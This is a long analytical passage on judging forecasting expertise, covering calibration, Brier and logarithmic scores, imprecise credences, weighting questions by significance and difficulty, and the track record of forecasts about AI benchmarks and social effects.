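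Pettigrew separates Tang's two conditions to make the two accounts agree. In one example, someone draws a ball from an urn in which half the balls are white. She sees that the ball is white and numbered 73, but she bases her credence on the number alone, and so gives 0.5 to the proposition that ball 73 is white. Pettigrew says that her credence is justified in one sense, because it fits the ground she used, but unjustified in another, because it doesn't fit everything she saw. The same applies to the forecaster who says 20% every morning.

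Both accounts face what Pettigrew calls the Connection Problem. People value justified credences more than unjustified ones, and neither account explains why. A credence can match many quantities that nobody thinks are worth matching, such as the proportion of people with the same evidence who hold it. Calibration has no obvious value of its own either. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in a truth and 0.01 in its negation is closer to the truth, but less well calibrated on those two propositions, than someone who gives both 0.5.

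Pettigrew's solution starts from accuracy. He assumes that a credence in a truth is better the higher it is, and a credence in a falsehood better the lower it is. A credence is justified if no alternative has a much higher expected accuracy, calculated from the objective probability given the person's grounds. With the Brier score, a credence of *q* in something whose objective probability is *p* has an expected score of

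*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Nobody can reduce the first term without better evidence, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If *p* is 0.7, a credence of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for 0.6 and 0.25 for 0.9. The same credence has the best expected score under any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule. Pettigrew therefore agrees with Dunn and Tang about which credences are justified, but he can also explain why they are good, because a person who matches the frequency is as accurate as the available evidence allows.

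His method also sets a threshold for all-or-nothing beliefs, which Goldman's theory left vague. If a true belief has value *R*, a false one has value −*W* and having no belief has value 0, then a belief has positive expected value only when its probability exceeds *W*/(*R* + *W*). For someone who thinks a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 75%.

### Reliable starting points

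These accounts judge each credence separately. Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (2026), points out that someone could satisfy them and still break the rules of Bayesianism, and tries to combine reliabilism with Bayesianism. Bayesians hold that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability and are updated by conditionalization. This means that when the person learns something, they adopt the credences they previously had on the assumption that it was true.

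Permissive Bayesianism places no further limits on the credences a person starts with. Beddor gives the example of Ira, who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese. Ira's credences are consistent, and no evidence logically compatible with that claim will ever change his certainty.

Beddor proposes that starting credences, or priors, are justified only if they are reliable enough. He defines their reliability as their average accuracy across situations relevantly similar to the person's own. Suppose it is raining in half of those situations. A prior of 0.9 that it is raining then has an average Brier score of 0.41, a prior of 0.2 has 0.34, and the best prior, 0.5, has 0.25. The most reliable prior always equals the share of similar situations in which the proposition is true.

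Beddor applies this test to single credences and to whole sets of them. Suppose someone is certain of a proposition that is true in every similar situation, but also gives its negation a probability of 0.1. Her credence in the proposition is perfectly reliable, and Beddor welcomes this result because few people are fully consistent. But her credences as a set can't be as reliable as possible, because the most reliable set always obeys the laws of probability.

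Credences formed after seeing evidence need a different test. If someone looks out of the window and it seems to be raining, and such appearances are right 90% of the time, her credence that it is raining should rise to 0.9, even though 0.9 would have been a bad prior. Beddor therefore scores a method of updating by the average accuracy of the credences it leads to. For someone with the most reliable priors, conditionalization is the most reliable of the methods that always respond to the same evidence in the same way, provided that what she learns is true and she knows exactly what she has learned. With bad priors, conditionalization can make credences much less accurate. If Ira expects each green emerald to make the next one less likely to be green, he will get further from the truth with every emerald he sees.

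Two forecasters of AI who have read the same papers and updated correctly can still disagree because their priors differ. On Beddor's account, one may be more justified than the other, because one prior may be more accurate across similar situations. The dispute then has a right answer, but nobody can find it, because nobody can list the situations relevantly similar to ours and count how many end in catastrophe.

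Beddor suggests that the standard for "reliable enough" is the best score the person is able to achieve. Tang had already objected to a similar idea, arguing that a person who can't follow a simple inference would have perfectly justified credences merely because they could do no better. Beddor can answer that such credences are justified but fall short of the ideal. The standard is still less convincing for experts, because a person can do their best without being an expert.

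### Calibration, accuracy or both

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give a mathematical reason not to define an expert as someone who is unusually well calibrated. Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a weather forecaster can guarantee good long-run calibration, whatever the weather does, by following a procedure that requires no knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration alone.

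Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. Anyone who has Gita's record can replace her 0.5 with 0.75 and her 0.2 with 0, which turns her forecasts into Felix's. Foster and Hart show that this also works without hindsight. Their method replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on the previous occasions when the forecaster gave that number. Over a long run, this improves the Brier score by about the forecaster's calibration error. No such replacement can help Emma, because her forecasts contain no information about which events will happen.

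Dunn accepts that calibration leaves out something valuable. He describes two ways to diagnose a broken finger in 100 patients with swelling, 70 of whom have a fracture. The first uses only the swelling and assigns every patient a 0.7 probability of fracture. The second also uses pain. It assigns 0.9 to the 50 patients in severe pain, of whom 45 have a fracture, and 0.5 to the other 50, of whom 25 do. Both methods are perfectly calibrated, but any doctor would choose the second. Its refinement score is 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the first, and lower is better. Dunn says that the two are equally reliable and that the second has a different virtue, perhaps the one Goldman calls power.

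Discrimination is comparable to power, up to a point. Cleo was reliable but had beliefs about only two of a hundred questions, so she had almost nothing to offer. Emma has a similar weakness, because she answers every question but her answers give no information about any particular one. However, discrimination doesn't account for unanswered questions. If Cleo assigned a probability of 1 to each of her two beliefs and declined to answer the rest, her Brier score would be a perfect 0. Her score would reflect her lack of power only if everyone had to answer the same questions, or if each refusal counted as a forecast of 0.5, which would give her a score of 0.245.

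Discrimination isn't enough by itself either, because the formula gives the same score whether the events given higher probabilities happen more often or less often. Someone who gave 0 to the three events that happened and 1 to the seven that didn't would have the highest possible discrimination for those questions, 0.21, and the worst possible Brier score, 1. A listener who believed her would be wrong every time, though a statistician who knew her record could reverse her forecasts and use them.

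How much calibration matters therefore depends on whether the listener can correct the forecasts. A weather service with ten years of someone's forecasts can do so easily. A reader who hears that there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 has no resolved forecasts of that kind to work from, and must either take the number at face value or guess at an adjustment. For such forecasts, an expert needs to be both well calibrated and able to discriminate, just as an expert with all-or-nothing beliefs needs both reliability and power. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, but it also includes base-rate uncertainty, so comparing scores across different sets of questions requires adjusting for difficulty.

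### Very small probabilities

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score. In its lower-is-better form, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, and the two often rank forecasters similarly when probabilities are moderate. They differ more when probabilities are tiny, as in some forecasts of AI catastrophe. The table includes the medians of the two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, 20% and 0.12%, along with a forecast a hundred times lower and a forecast of zero.

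| Forecast | Brier, if it doesn't happen | Brier, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't happen | Logarithmic, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 0.12% | 0.0000014 | 0.998 | 0.0012 | 6.7 |
| 0.0012% | almost 0 | 0.99998 | 0.000012 | 11.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

If an event happens, someone who gave it about 1 chance in 800 gets almost the same Brier score as someone who called it impossible. Their logarithmic scores are very different, because the gap between those scores depends on the ratio of the two probabilities rather than their absolute difference.

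Seismologists regularly face this problem. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, consider an event with a true probability of 0.001, comparable to estimates for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. On average, a forecast of 0 gets a better Brier score than any forecast above 0.002, so someone who says 0.003, three times the true probability, does worse than someone who rules the earthquake out. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from such examples that the Brier score encourages forecasts of zero and is not a reliable way to choose between forecasters.

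The Brier score is strictly proper, so it rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that an event has a probability of 0.001 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.001. The problem is how the score ranks inaccurate forecasters. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out that it penalizes an overestimate and an equally large underestimate equally. When the true probability is near zero, an underestimate can only be small, so its penalty is small too. Serafini and colleagues think the choice of score should depend on what the forecasts are for. They suggest that the logarithmic score may be better where false confidence could lead to deaths, as in a public alarm system. Its drawback is that one surprise can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts, and a single forecast of zero for something that happens brings an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

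Neither score helps much until some rare events have happened. If 100 independent events each have a true probability of 0.1%, there is about a 90% chance that none of them occurs. A forecaster who said 0 every time would then score perfectly on both. Serafini and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasters' scores, and preferring neither forecaster if the interval includes zero.

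### When the forecast is a range

Some forecasters give a range of probabilities, such as "between 5% and 30%", because they think a single number would imply more knowledge than they have. When someone gives many 80% ranges for dates, such as the date of AGI, we can check whether about 80% of the ranges contain the true date. We can't check a range of probabilities for one event this way, because the event either happens or doesn't, and neither result is a probability that could fall within the range.

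Philosophers call such a state an imprecise credence, and some think evidence can require one. In an example from Scott Sturgeon, all you know about a box of balls is that between 80% and 90% of them are red. Sturgeon thinks your credence that you will draw a red ball should be the whole range from 0.8 to 0.9, rather than any single number within it.

Tang's *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences* grants this for the sake of argument and finds that the measures above can't handle it. The natural way to extend calibration is to require the frequency of true propositions to fall within the stated range. But then wider ranges are always safer, and someone who answers "between 0% and 100%" to everything is perfectly calibrated.

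Brier scores have a similar problem when experts give ranges. One proposal is to score a range by whichever end is closer to the outcome. A range from 0.5 to 0.61 then scores 0.152 if the event happens and 0.25 if it doesn't, which beats a plain 0.6 in both cases (0.16 and 0.36). The range from 0 to 1 always gets a perfect score. Using the midpoint instead would score that range the same as 0.5, which would remove the difference that defenders of ranges care about.

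Adding a penalty for width doesn't solve the problem. A range from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.01 plus the penalty whatever happens, and 0.5 always scores 0.25. The range therefore always does better if the penalty is below 0.24, always does worse if it is above 0.24, and always ties if it is exactly 0.24. No penalty makes the range right for one body of evidence and 0.5 right for another. Tang also cites Miriam Schoenfield's more general result that, on any acceptable numerical measure of accuracy, some precise credence is at least as accurate as a given range, however things turn out.

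Tang responds that when a person says "80% to 90%", there may be no fact about which number in that range is their credence, so the range need not be a separate kind of attitude. He thinks an account based on grounds can accommodate this if the objective probability given those grounds is indeterminate over the same range.

A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is between 50% and 70% can't tell which report has the best expected score, because the answer varies across the range. The person using the forecast can help by explaining how she will turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging it or preparing for the worst case. If she announced only that she would average, the forecaster could report 60% instead of the range and lose nothing. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that if she announces several possible rules and the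 probability of using each, a suitable score gives the forecaster a reason to report the whole range truthfully.

They note that a range can also represent several forecasters who disagree. A government that treated the two medians from 2023 as a range from 0.12% to 20% would plan for a 20% risk under a worst-case rule, or about 10% if it averaged the two ends. The choice between those rules depends on how much caution the government wants, not on how accurate the forecasters are.

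## Do all questions count equally?

The definitions of expertise count true beliefs and the Brier score averages over questions, so both treat all questions alike unless someone assigns weights. This is a problem for judging forecasters of AI. Suppose one forecaster correctly predicts next year's scores on twenty benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. Another has only one opinion about AI, that it will double unemployment within ten years, and he is right. The first has twenty true beliefs to the second's one, but a government would probably have gained more from listening to the second.

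### Why truths are hard to count

In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, Treanor (2012) collects several versions of a familiar objection to counting truths. William Alston remarks that if people only wanted more truths, they could do no better than memorise telephone directories. Michael DePaul compares the beliefs that make up a well-established scientific theory and its evidence with an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums and passing thoughts, and suspects that most people would think the first set better. Philosophers usually conclude that inquiry aims at significant truths, not merely many truths.

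The objection also applies to the improved definitions of expertise. Someone who had learned the file size and release date of every AI model would have plenty of the reliability and power that Grundmann requires. Croce reports that Goldman admits his 2018 requirement of a "very substantial" number of true beliefs is unclear. Raising the number would not exclude someone who knows only trivia, because there are so many trivial truths.

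Treanor thinks the objection wrongly assumes that every true sentence contains the same amount of truth. A sentence giving the distance between two grains of sand conveys five truths, because it also implies that each thing is a grain of sand and that each exists. Bertrand Russell said that "Socrates is dead" is two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs, except that the amount of truth in a sentence varies far more than the amount of whisky in a swig.

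Breaking sentences into their simplest parts doesn't solve the problem. In *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor doubts that ordinary sentences have simplest parts, and adds an argument that works even if they do. A tourist pamphlet about a Scottish castle contains less truth than the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, so it leaves out more. But each leaves out infinitely many truths, and the two infinities are most plausibly the same size. If so, one body of truth can be larger than another without containing more truths.

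Forecasting tournaments have a finite version of this problem. An organiser who wants to know how well AI models will do on a coding test can ask whether any model will score above 70%, or ask ten such questions with thresholds from 50% to 95%. Nothing about AI determines which approach is correct, but the second gives the coding test ten times as much influence on the result. The ten answers are also related, because a forecaster who badly misjudges the pace of progress will get most of them wrong, and those errors may reflect a single mistake.

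### Where the weights could come from

According to Olsson's *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2011), Goldman's *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) proposes that a belief has value when it answers a question that interests the person who holds it. Its value equals the person's credence in the true answer. If Mary wonders whether it will rain tomorrow, has a credence of 0.8 that it will, and it does rain, her belief is worth 0.8. Scoring forecasters this way would reward exaggeration, just as averaging unsquared gaps does, but a tournament could choose questions based on people's interests and still use the Brier score.

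Interest is all or nothing here. *Epistemic Value Theory and Social Epistemology* (2005) argues that Goldman should have gone further and weighted each true belief by how interested we are in the topic. Critics had objected that a value that depends on people's other interests isn't an epistemic value (one that concerns knowledge and truth). The article replies that a theory meant to guide real people's decisions has to include such interests.

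If questions are weighted by how much they interest someone, it matters whose interests set the weights. If the forecaster's own interests do, he could count as more expert by losing interest in every question he gets wrong. The listener's interests are a better choice. An investor and a trade union may then rank the same two forecasters differently without either making a mistake. The truth of the answers doesn't depend on anyone's interests, and neither does the ranking once the weights are fixed.

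Weights could instead come from the subject itself, if some truths explain more of it than others. Kitcher held such a view in 1993 and describes it in *The Third Way* (2002). On that view, truths are significant if they identify natural kinds, the categories into which nature itself divides, or state general principles that unify many facts. A law relating computing power to the abilities of AI models would then count for more than any one benchmark score. This fits Fileva's view in *What Do Experts Know?* that someone with many true beliefs but no deeper understanding is not an expert.

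Such weights would be the same for everyone, but it is difficult to say what would justify them. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, considers the suggestion that a truth is significant if it helps people discover more truths. But helping someone catalogue trivia doesn't make a truth significant, so the further truths must themselves be significant, and we would then have to explain what makes them so. Weighting by explanatory importance might also give little weight to what the public most wants to know. For example, whether unemployment doubles could matter enormously to people but explain very little about AI.

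Kitcher later gave up the idea that significance is independent of context. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, he holds that inquiry seeks significant truth and that standards of significance vary. He represents them with "significance graphs", in which arrows show how one question gets its importance from another. Magnus gives the example of syphilis, where researchers once studied how cases varied with climate and season because the pattern might reveal the cause. After they discovered the bacillus, the arrow disappeared and the question lost its significance, though its answer was as true as before.

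Benchmark questions often get their importance from other questions in this way. A score on a coding test matters to most people only because it may indicate whether AI can do programmers' work, which affects employment. If models score well but still do the work badly, the score loses most of its importance.

The chain has to start with questions that people care about for their own sake. Kitcher thinks some of these are practical and others, such as what the past was like, come from natural curiosity. He denies that this makes truth relative too. A map must match the territory, but people decide what it should include and how precise it should be.

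Kitcher also has an answer to who should decide. He imagines an ideal discussion in which citizens learn about each other's preferences and vote on their priorities. Experts then advise on which research would serve those priorities, and the citizens vote again on what to pursue. He thinks research should pursue what the citizens would have chosen, though he doesn't suggest that anyone hold the discussion.

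If a tournament followed Kitcher's approach, the public would decide how much the large questions matter, and specialists would judge how much each benchmark question bears on them. Fileva supports a similar division of labour. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but weighing those infections against loneliness and lost income is outside their expertise. Similarly, skill at forecasting AI doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many benchmark questions one question about mass unemployment should count for.

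If Treanor is right, nobody may need to choose the weights. A sentence about how stars form may be worth more than one about grains of sand simply because it contains more truth. But Treanor doesn't say how to measure the amount of truth. He considers measuring it by how much a person can do with what they have learned, and rejects this because abilities are as hard to count as truths.

A measure of this kind would also apply more naturally to answers than to questions. "Unemployment will be between 7% and 8%" rules out far more than "unemployment will not triple", though both are on the same subject. A complete record of the temperature in every data centre might contain a vast amount of truth and still not help a listener decide which forecaster to believe.

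If one forecaster gets everything right that another does, and more, she scores higher however the questions are weighted, as long as every question counts for something. Magnus accepts this principle but points out that it rarely settles a choice between scientific theories. It will rarely settle a choice between forecasters either, because each usually gets something right that the other gets wrong.

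### Nine right answers against eight

Suppose a tournament asks ten questions about benchmarks and two about large social effects, such as whether AI will push unemployment above 10%. Forecaster P gets nine benchmark questions and neither social question right. Forecaster Q gets six benchmark questions and both social questions right. If each social question counts as much as *w* benchmark questions, P scores 9 and Q scores 6 + 2*w*, so Q is ahead whenever *w* is more than 1.5.

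| How the questions count | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 9 | 8 |
| Each social question counts 1.5 times | 9 | 9 |
| Each social question counts 5 times | 9 | 16 |
| All equally, but each benchmark question split into two | 18 | 14 |

People can agree on the ranking without agreeing on the exact weight. If the investor thinks a social question is worth three benchmark questions and the union thinks it is worth fifty, both should prefer Q. An organiser can therefore report the weight at which the ranking changes and let readers decide whether their own weight is above or below it.

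The last row of the table shows the counting problem. If the organiser splits each benchmark question into two, and each forecaster gets both halves right or both wrong, the social questions need a weight of more than 3 for Q to be ahead, even though neither forecaster's knowledge has changed. A weight therefore means little unless the organiser also says how finely the questions divide the subject.

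Heavier weights also make the result depend on less evidence. When each social question counts five times, the two together provide half the points. Someone tossing a coin would get both right one time in four. Q may be the forecaster to listen to about unemployment, but two correct answers are weak evidence of reliability.

The same weights work with probabilities: the organiser multiplies each squared gap by the question's weight before averaging. Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, provided that the weight doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose a question counts *w* times if the event happens and once if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the event has a probability *p* then gets the best expected score by reporting

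*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

With a weight of 5 and a belief of 10%, the best report is about 36%.

This distortion is easy to introduce by accident, because people tend to notice which questions were important after something dramatic happens. Kitcher observes that people may value a discovery very differently afterwards from how they expected to. Organisers who want honest forecasts should still fix the weights in advance, even if some later look wrong.

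### Adjusting for difficulty

A question's difficulty is separate from its significance. The last digit of the number of papers at next year's main machine-learning conference is very hard to predict but hardly matters. Almost anyone can predict whether the largest AI companies will still exist next month, even though the answer matters a great deal. Weights reflect how much a right answer is worth, while an adjustment for difficulty is meant to show how much skill it took.

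The most common adjustment is the skill score, which compares a forecaster with a reference forecaster on the same questions:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference forecaster's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, someone who matches the reference gets 0, and someone who does worse than the reference gets a negative score. If the reference is Emma, who gave each of her ten events a 30% chance, Felix gets 0.64 and Gita gets 0.41. If the reference is someone who always says 50%, Emma herself gets 0.16, even though her forecasts have no discrimination.

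Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, gives an example of how much an easy set of questions can inflate people's apparent reliability. At a factory where exactly one in every thousand widgets is known to be defective, Smith plays a video game and stamps every widget "OK" without examining it, so he is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones carefully tests each widget with a detector and is right only 997 times in 1,000. Adler uses the case to argue against reliabilism, because Jones can know that a widget is sound and Smith can't, even though Smith has the better truth-ratio.

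The skill score removes Smith's advantage. If he gives each widget a 99.9% chance of being sound, he does exactly as well as a reference forecaster who knows only the defect rate, so his score is 0. But Jones scores even lower, about −2, if her stamps count as certainties, because the detector raises about three false alarms for each real defect. Adler adds a third inspector, Brown, who combines the detector's reading with the known defect rate. Brown should give a widget that fails the test only about a 25% chance of being defective, and his expected skill score is about 0.25.

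The factory is still better off with Jones than with Smith if missing one defect is worse than raising three false alarms. Even after adjusting for difficulty, we have to judge which errors matter.

Questions about whether something new will happen by a certain date can also make forecasters look more reliable than they are, because the answer is usually "no". In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about current events to test AI forecasting systems. Of the questions that resolved, 71% resolved "no", close to the usual share on Metaculus. Someone who always answered "no" would therefore have been right on 71% of them.

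The best of the AI systems, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had a Brier score of 0.134. A forecaster who always said 29% would have scored 0.207, which gives the system a skill score of about 0.35. Compared with a forecaster who always said 50%, its skill score is 0.46. Both forecasters would be easy to beat on benchmark questions, since benchmark scores tend to rise from year to year. A better reference for those questions would be a forecast that extends the recent trend, which takes no expertise to make.

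Another method compares each forecaster with other people who answered the same questions. Suppose Rosa answers only easy questions and has a Brier score of 0.03, where her peers average 0.02. Sam answers only hard ones and scores 0.25, where his peers average 0.30. Rosa's score is much better than Sam's, but she did slightly worse than her peers, while he did better than his. This method needs no artificial reference forecaster, but it depends on who the peers are, and Sam's advantage means little if his were careless. The forecasts also have to be made at the same time. Anyone who answered the spring 2026 survey after METR published its new result had a much easier question.

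Item-response models, which come from educational testing, estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together. A common version gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly as

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker people. When *a* is 1, the probability is 73% if ability exceeds difficulty by one unit and 27% if it falls short by one unit. Researchers estimate these values by finding the ones that best fit everyone's answers. For probability forecasts, they can fit a similar model to the scores.

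These models distinguish difficult questions from unpredictable ones. If strong forecasters do no better than weak ones on a question, *a* is close to zero, and a right answer earns almost no credit. That is appropriate for a coin toss, which nobody can predict. But the models work only if some people answer questions from more than one part of the tournament. If P's group answered only benchmark questions and Q's group answered only social ones, we could not tell from the data whether one group was more able or just had easier questions.

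### Questions chosen because they can resolve

All of these adjustments require outcomes, so organisers look for questions that will resolve clearly and soon. Bosse and colleagues describe this selection in unusual detail. Their AI agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and forecasts of company revenue. A draft survived only if other agents gave it the top rating for overall quality, for lack of ambiguity and for how well an AI agent could resolve it. After duplicates were removed, about one in nine remained. None concerned events more than about three months away.

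They also wanted the questions to be consequential. But their quality check tested whether more research and better judgement would improve a forecast, which has more to do with difficulty. To address consequence, they relied on their choice of source material and a later review of the topics, which included diplomacy, regulation and court cases. Experienced forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and rated 25 as trivial or otherwise uninteresting. A draft question about a major long-term change would have failed, however important, because it could not resolve by the end of the year.

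Tournaments about AI are under the same pressure, because benchmark questions resolve much sooner than questions about social effects. Organisers may also replace a significant question with a similar one that is easier to resolve, as Metaculus does with its criteria for AGI. A forecaster could correctly predict when AI will meet those criteria and still be badly wrong about when AI can do most human work.

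Leaving out the large questions would do little harm if the people who forecast benchmarks best also forecast social effects best. P and Q illustrate the case where they don't. P leads by 9 to 6 until the two social questions resolve, whatever weight those questions have. Adjusting for difficulty wouldn't help Q either, because both forecasters answered the same ten benchmark questions.

Organisers can make such a result less misleading by stating in advance which larger question each short-term question is meant to inform. They can also report scores on benchmarks, government policy and social effects separately. P would then have a good score for benchmarks and no score yet for social effects, rather than a single total that readers might mistake for a measure of expertise on AI in general.

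## How accurate have forecasts about AI been so far?

The real record resembles the tournament in which P leads Q. Most resolved forecasts about AI concern benchmarks, while most forecasts about its effects on society are still open. On benchmarks, forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, though several prominent people in AI have publicly predicted too much.

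### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT had 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 domain experts) and ran in four stages in 2022. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the organisers designed the stages to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side of the main disagreements had materially changed the other's views.

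By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. Three were about benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which it did in July 2025.

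| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

A good forecast can still give the right answer a low probability. A benchmark score can fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so a forecaster has to spread probability over ranges of scores, and narrower ranges get less. Someone with no idea of the answer who spread it evenly would give the correct range 20% if there were five ranges and 10% if there were ten. A figure of 9.3% would be much worse than chance in the first case and about equal to it in the second. Comparing the groups is safer, because both answered the same questions. All three benchmark scores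 also came out well above what participants had expected, so the forecasts were clearly too low.

The domain experts therefore did better on AI, but there may not have been many of them. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that only five to nine domain experts and about 30 superforecasters answered the tournament's questions on when advanced AI will arrive. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two unusually optimistic experts could have noticeably shifted the average.

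Their advantage also disappears in the full set of 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

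In all these cases, the experts expected more from technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The AI and climate experts were different people, but specialists may tend to be optimistic about progress in their own field. If so, some of the AI experts' success could have come from this general optimism, which happened to be justified for AI between 2022 and 2025.

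Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have missed all four AI outcomes in the table, so its success on other questions is weak evidence about forecasting AI.

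The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, so someone in 2022 would have done better to use the median than to pick one participant from either group. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

Forecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH in a contest before the XPT. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, began commissioning forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022. The actual best score was 50.3%, mostly because a single model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7%. Steinhardt (2023) adds in *AI forecasting two years in* that he and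 the experts he had talked to informally also expected too little progress.

Some forecasters did much better the next year. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for June 2023. Both results fell well within the range he thought likely, with MATH (69.6%) at the 41st percentile and MMLU at the 66th. He judged the Metaculus crowd to have done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's range contained the MATH result, but its forecasters badly underestimated MMLU for the second year in a row. Steinhardt had criticised their median of 72.5% beforehand because he thought combining two existing techniques would already give 74.2%.

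The same contest suggests one reason why the superforecasters in the XPT trailed the experts. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva reached 50% around when those forecasts were due, and Steinhardt thinks the AI experts may have done better simply because they heard about its result in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, though not enough. Such an advantage is real but easy to share, since anyone who reads about Minerva gains it too.

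One person who took part in both contests commented on Steinhardt's article that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. If they had answered, they would have scored very well without forecasting anything. Employees of AI companies often have such information, and a good record of forecasting benchmark results may partly reflect it.

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and Hypermind. His own forecasts were among those he was judging, and he acknowledged that the ranking was based on only two questions. The XPT had no questions about 2023, so he had to compare its forecasts for 2024 with newer ones from Metaculus.

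Metaculus examined a much larger set, all the AI-related forecasts on its platform, and found that its crowd's forecasts robustly beat naive baselines. A critic had claimed that the crowd's forecasts were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about AI. Metaculus replied that this was true only of a small subset. Both can be right, since a crowd may be good at predicting quantities that follow a trend but poor at predicting whether a particular event will happen.

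### Surveys of researchers

Surveys of machine-learning researchers go back further than these contests but are harder to grade. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, the median researcher expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT was writing school essays by the end of 2022. The survey's dates are those by which the median researcher gave each event a 50% chance of happening, so about half of such events should happen early, and one early arrival doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. A fair grade would need many tasks and a clear test for each, and people still disagree about what counts as outperforming a human translator.

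In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median Grace and colleagues had obtained in 2022. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, so researchers had good reason to change their minds. But a 13-year shift in one year means that they either missed something important in 2022 or reacted too strongly to recent events in 2023, and nobody can tell which until such machines arrive.

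### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. It recruited most of its 421 respondents through social media and its newsletter. About three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, and about three-quarters also gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They are therefore unlike both the XPT's superforecasters and the general public. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the results:

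| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
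| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

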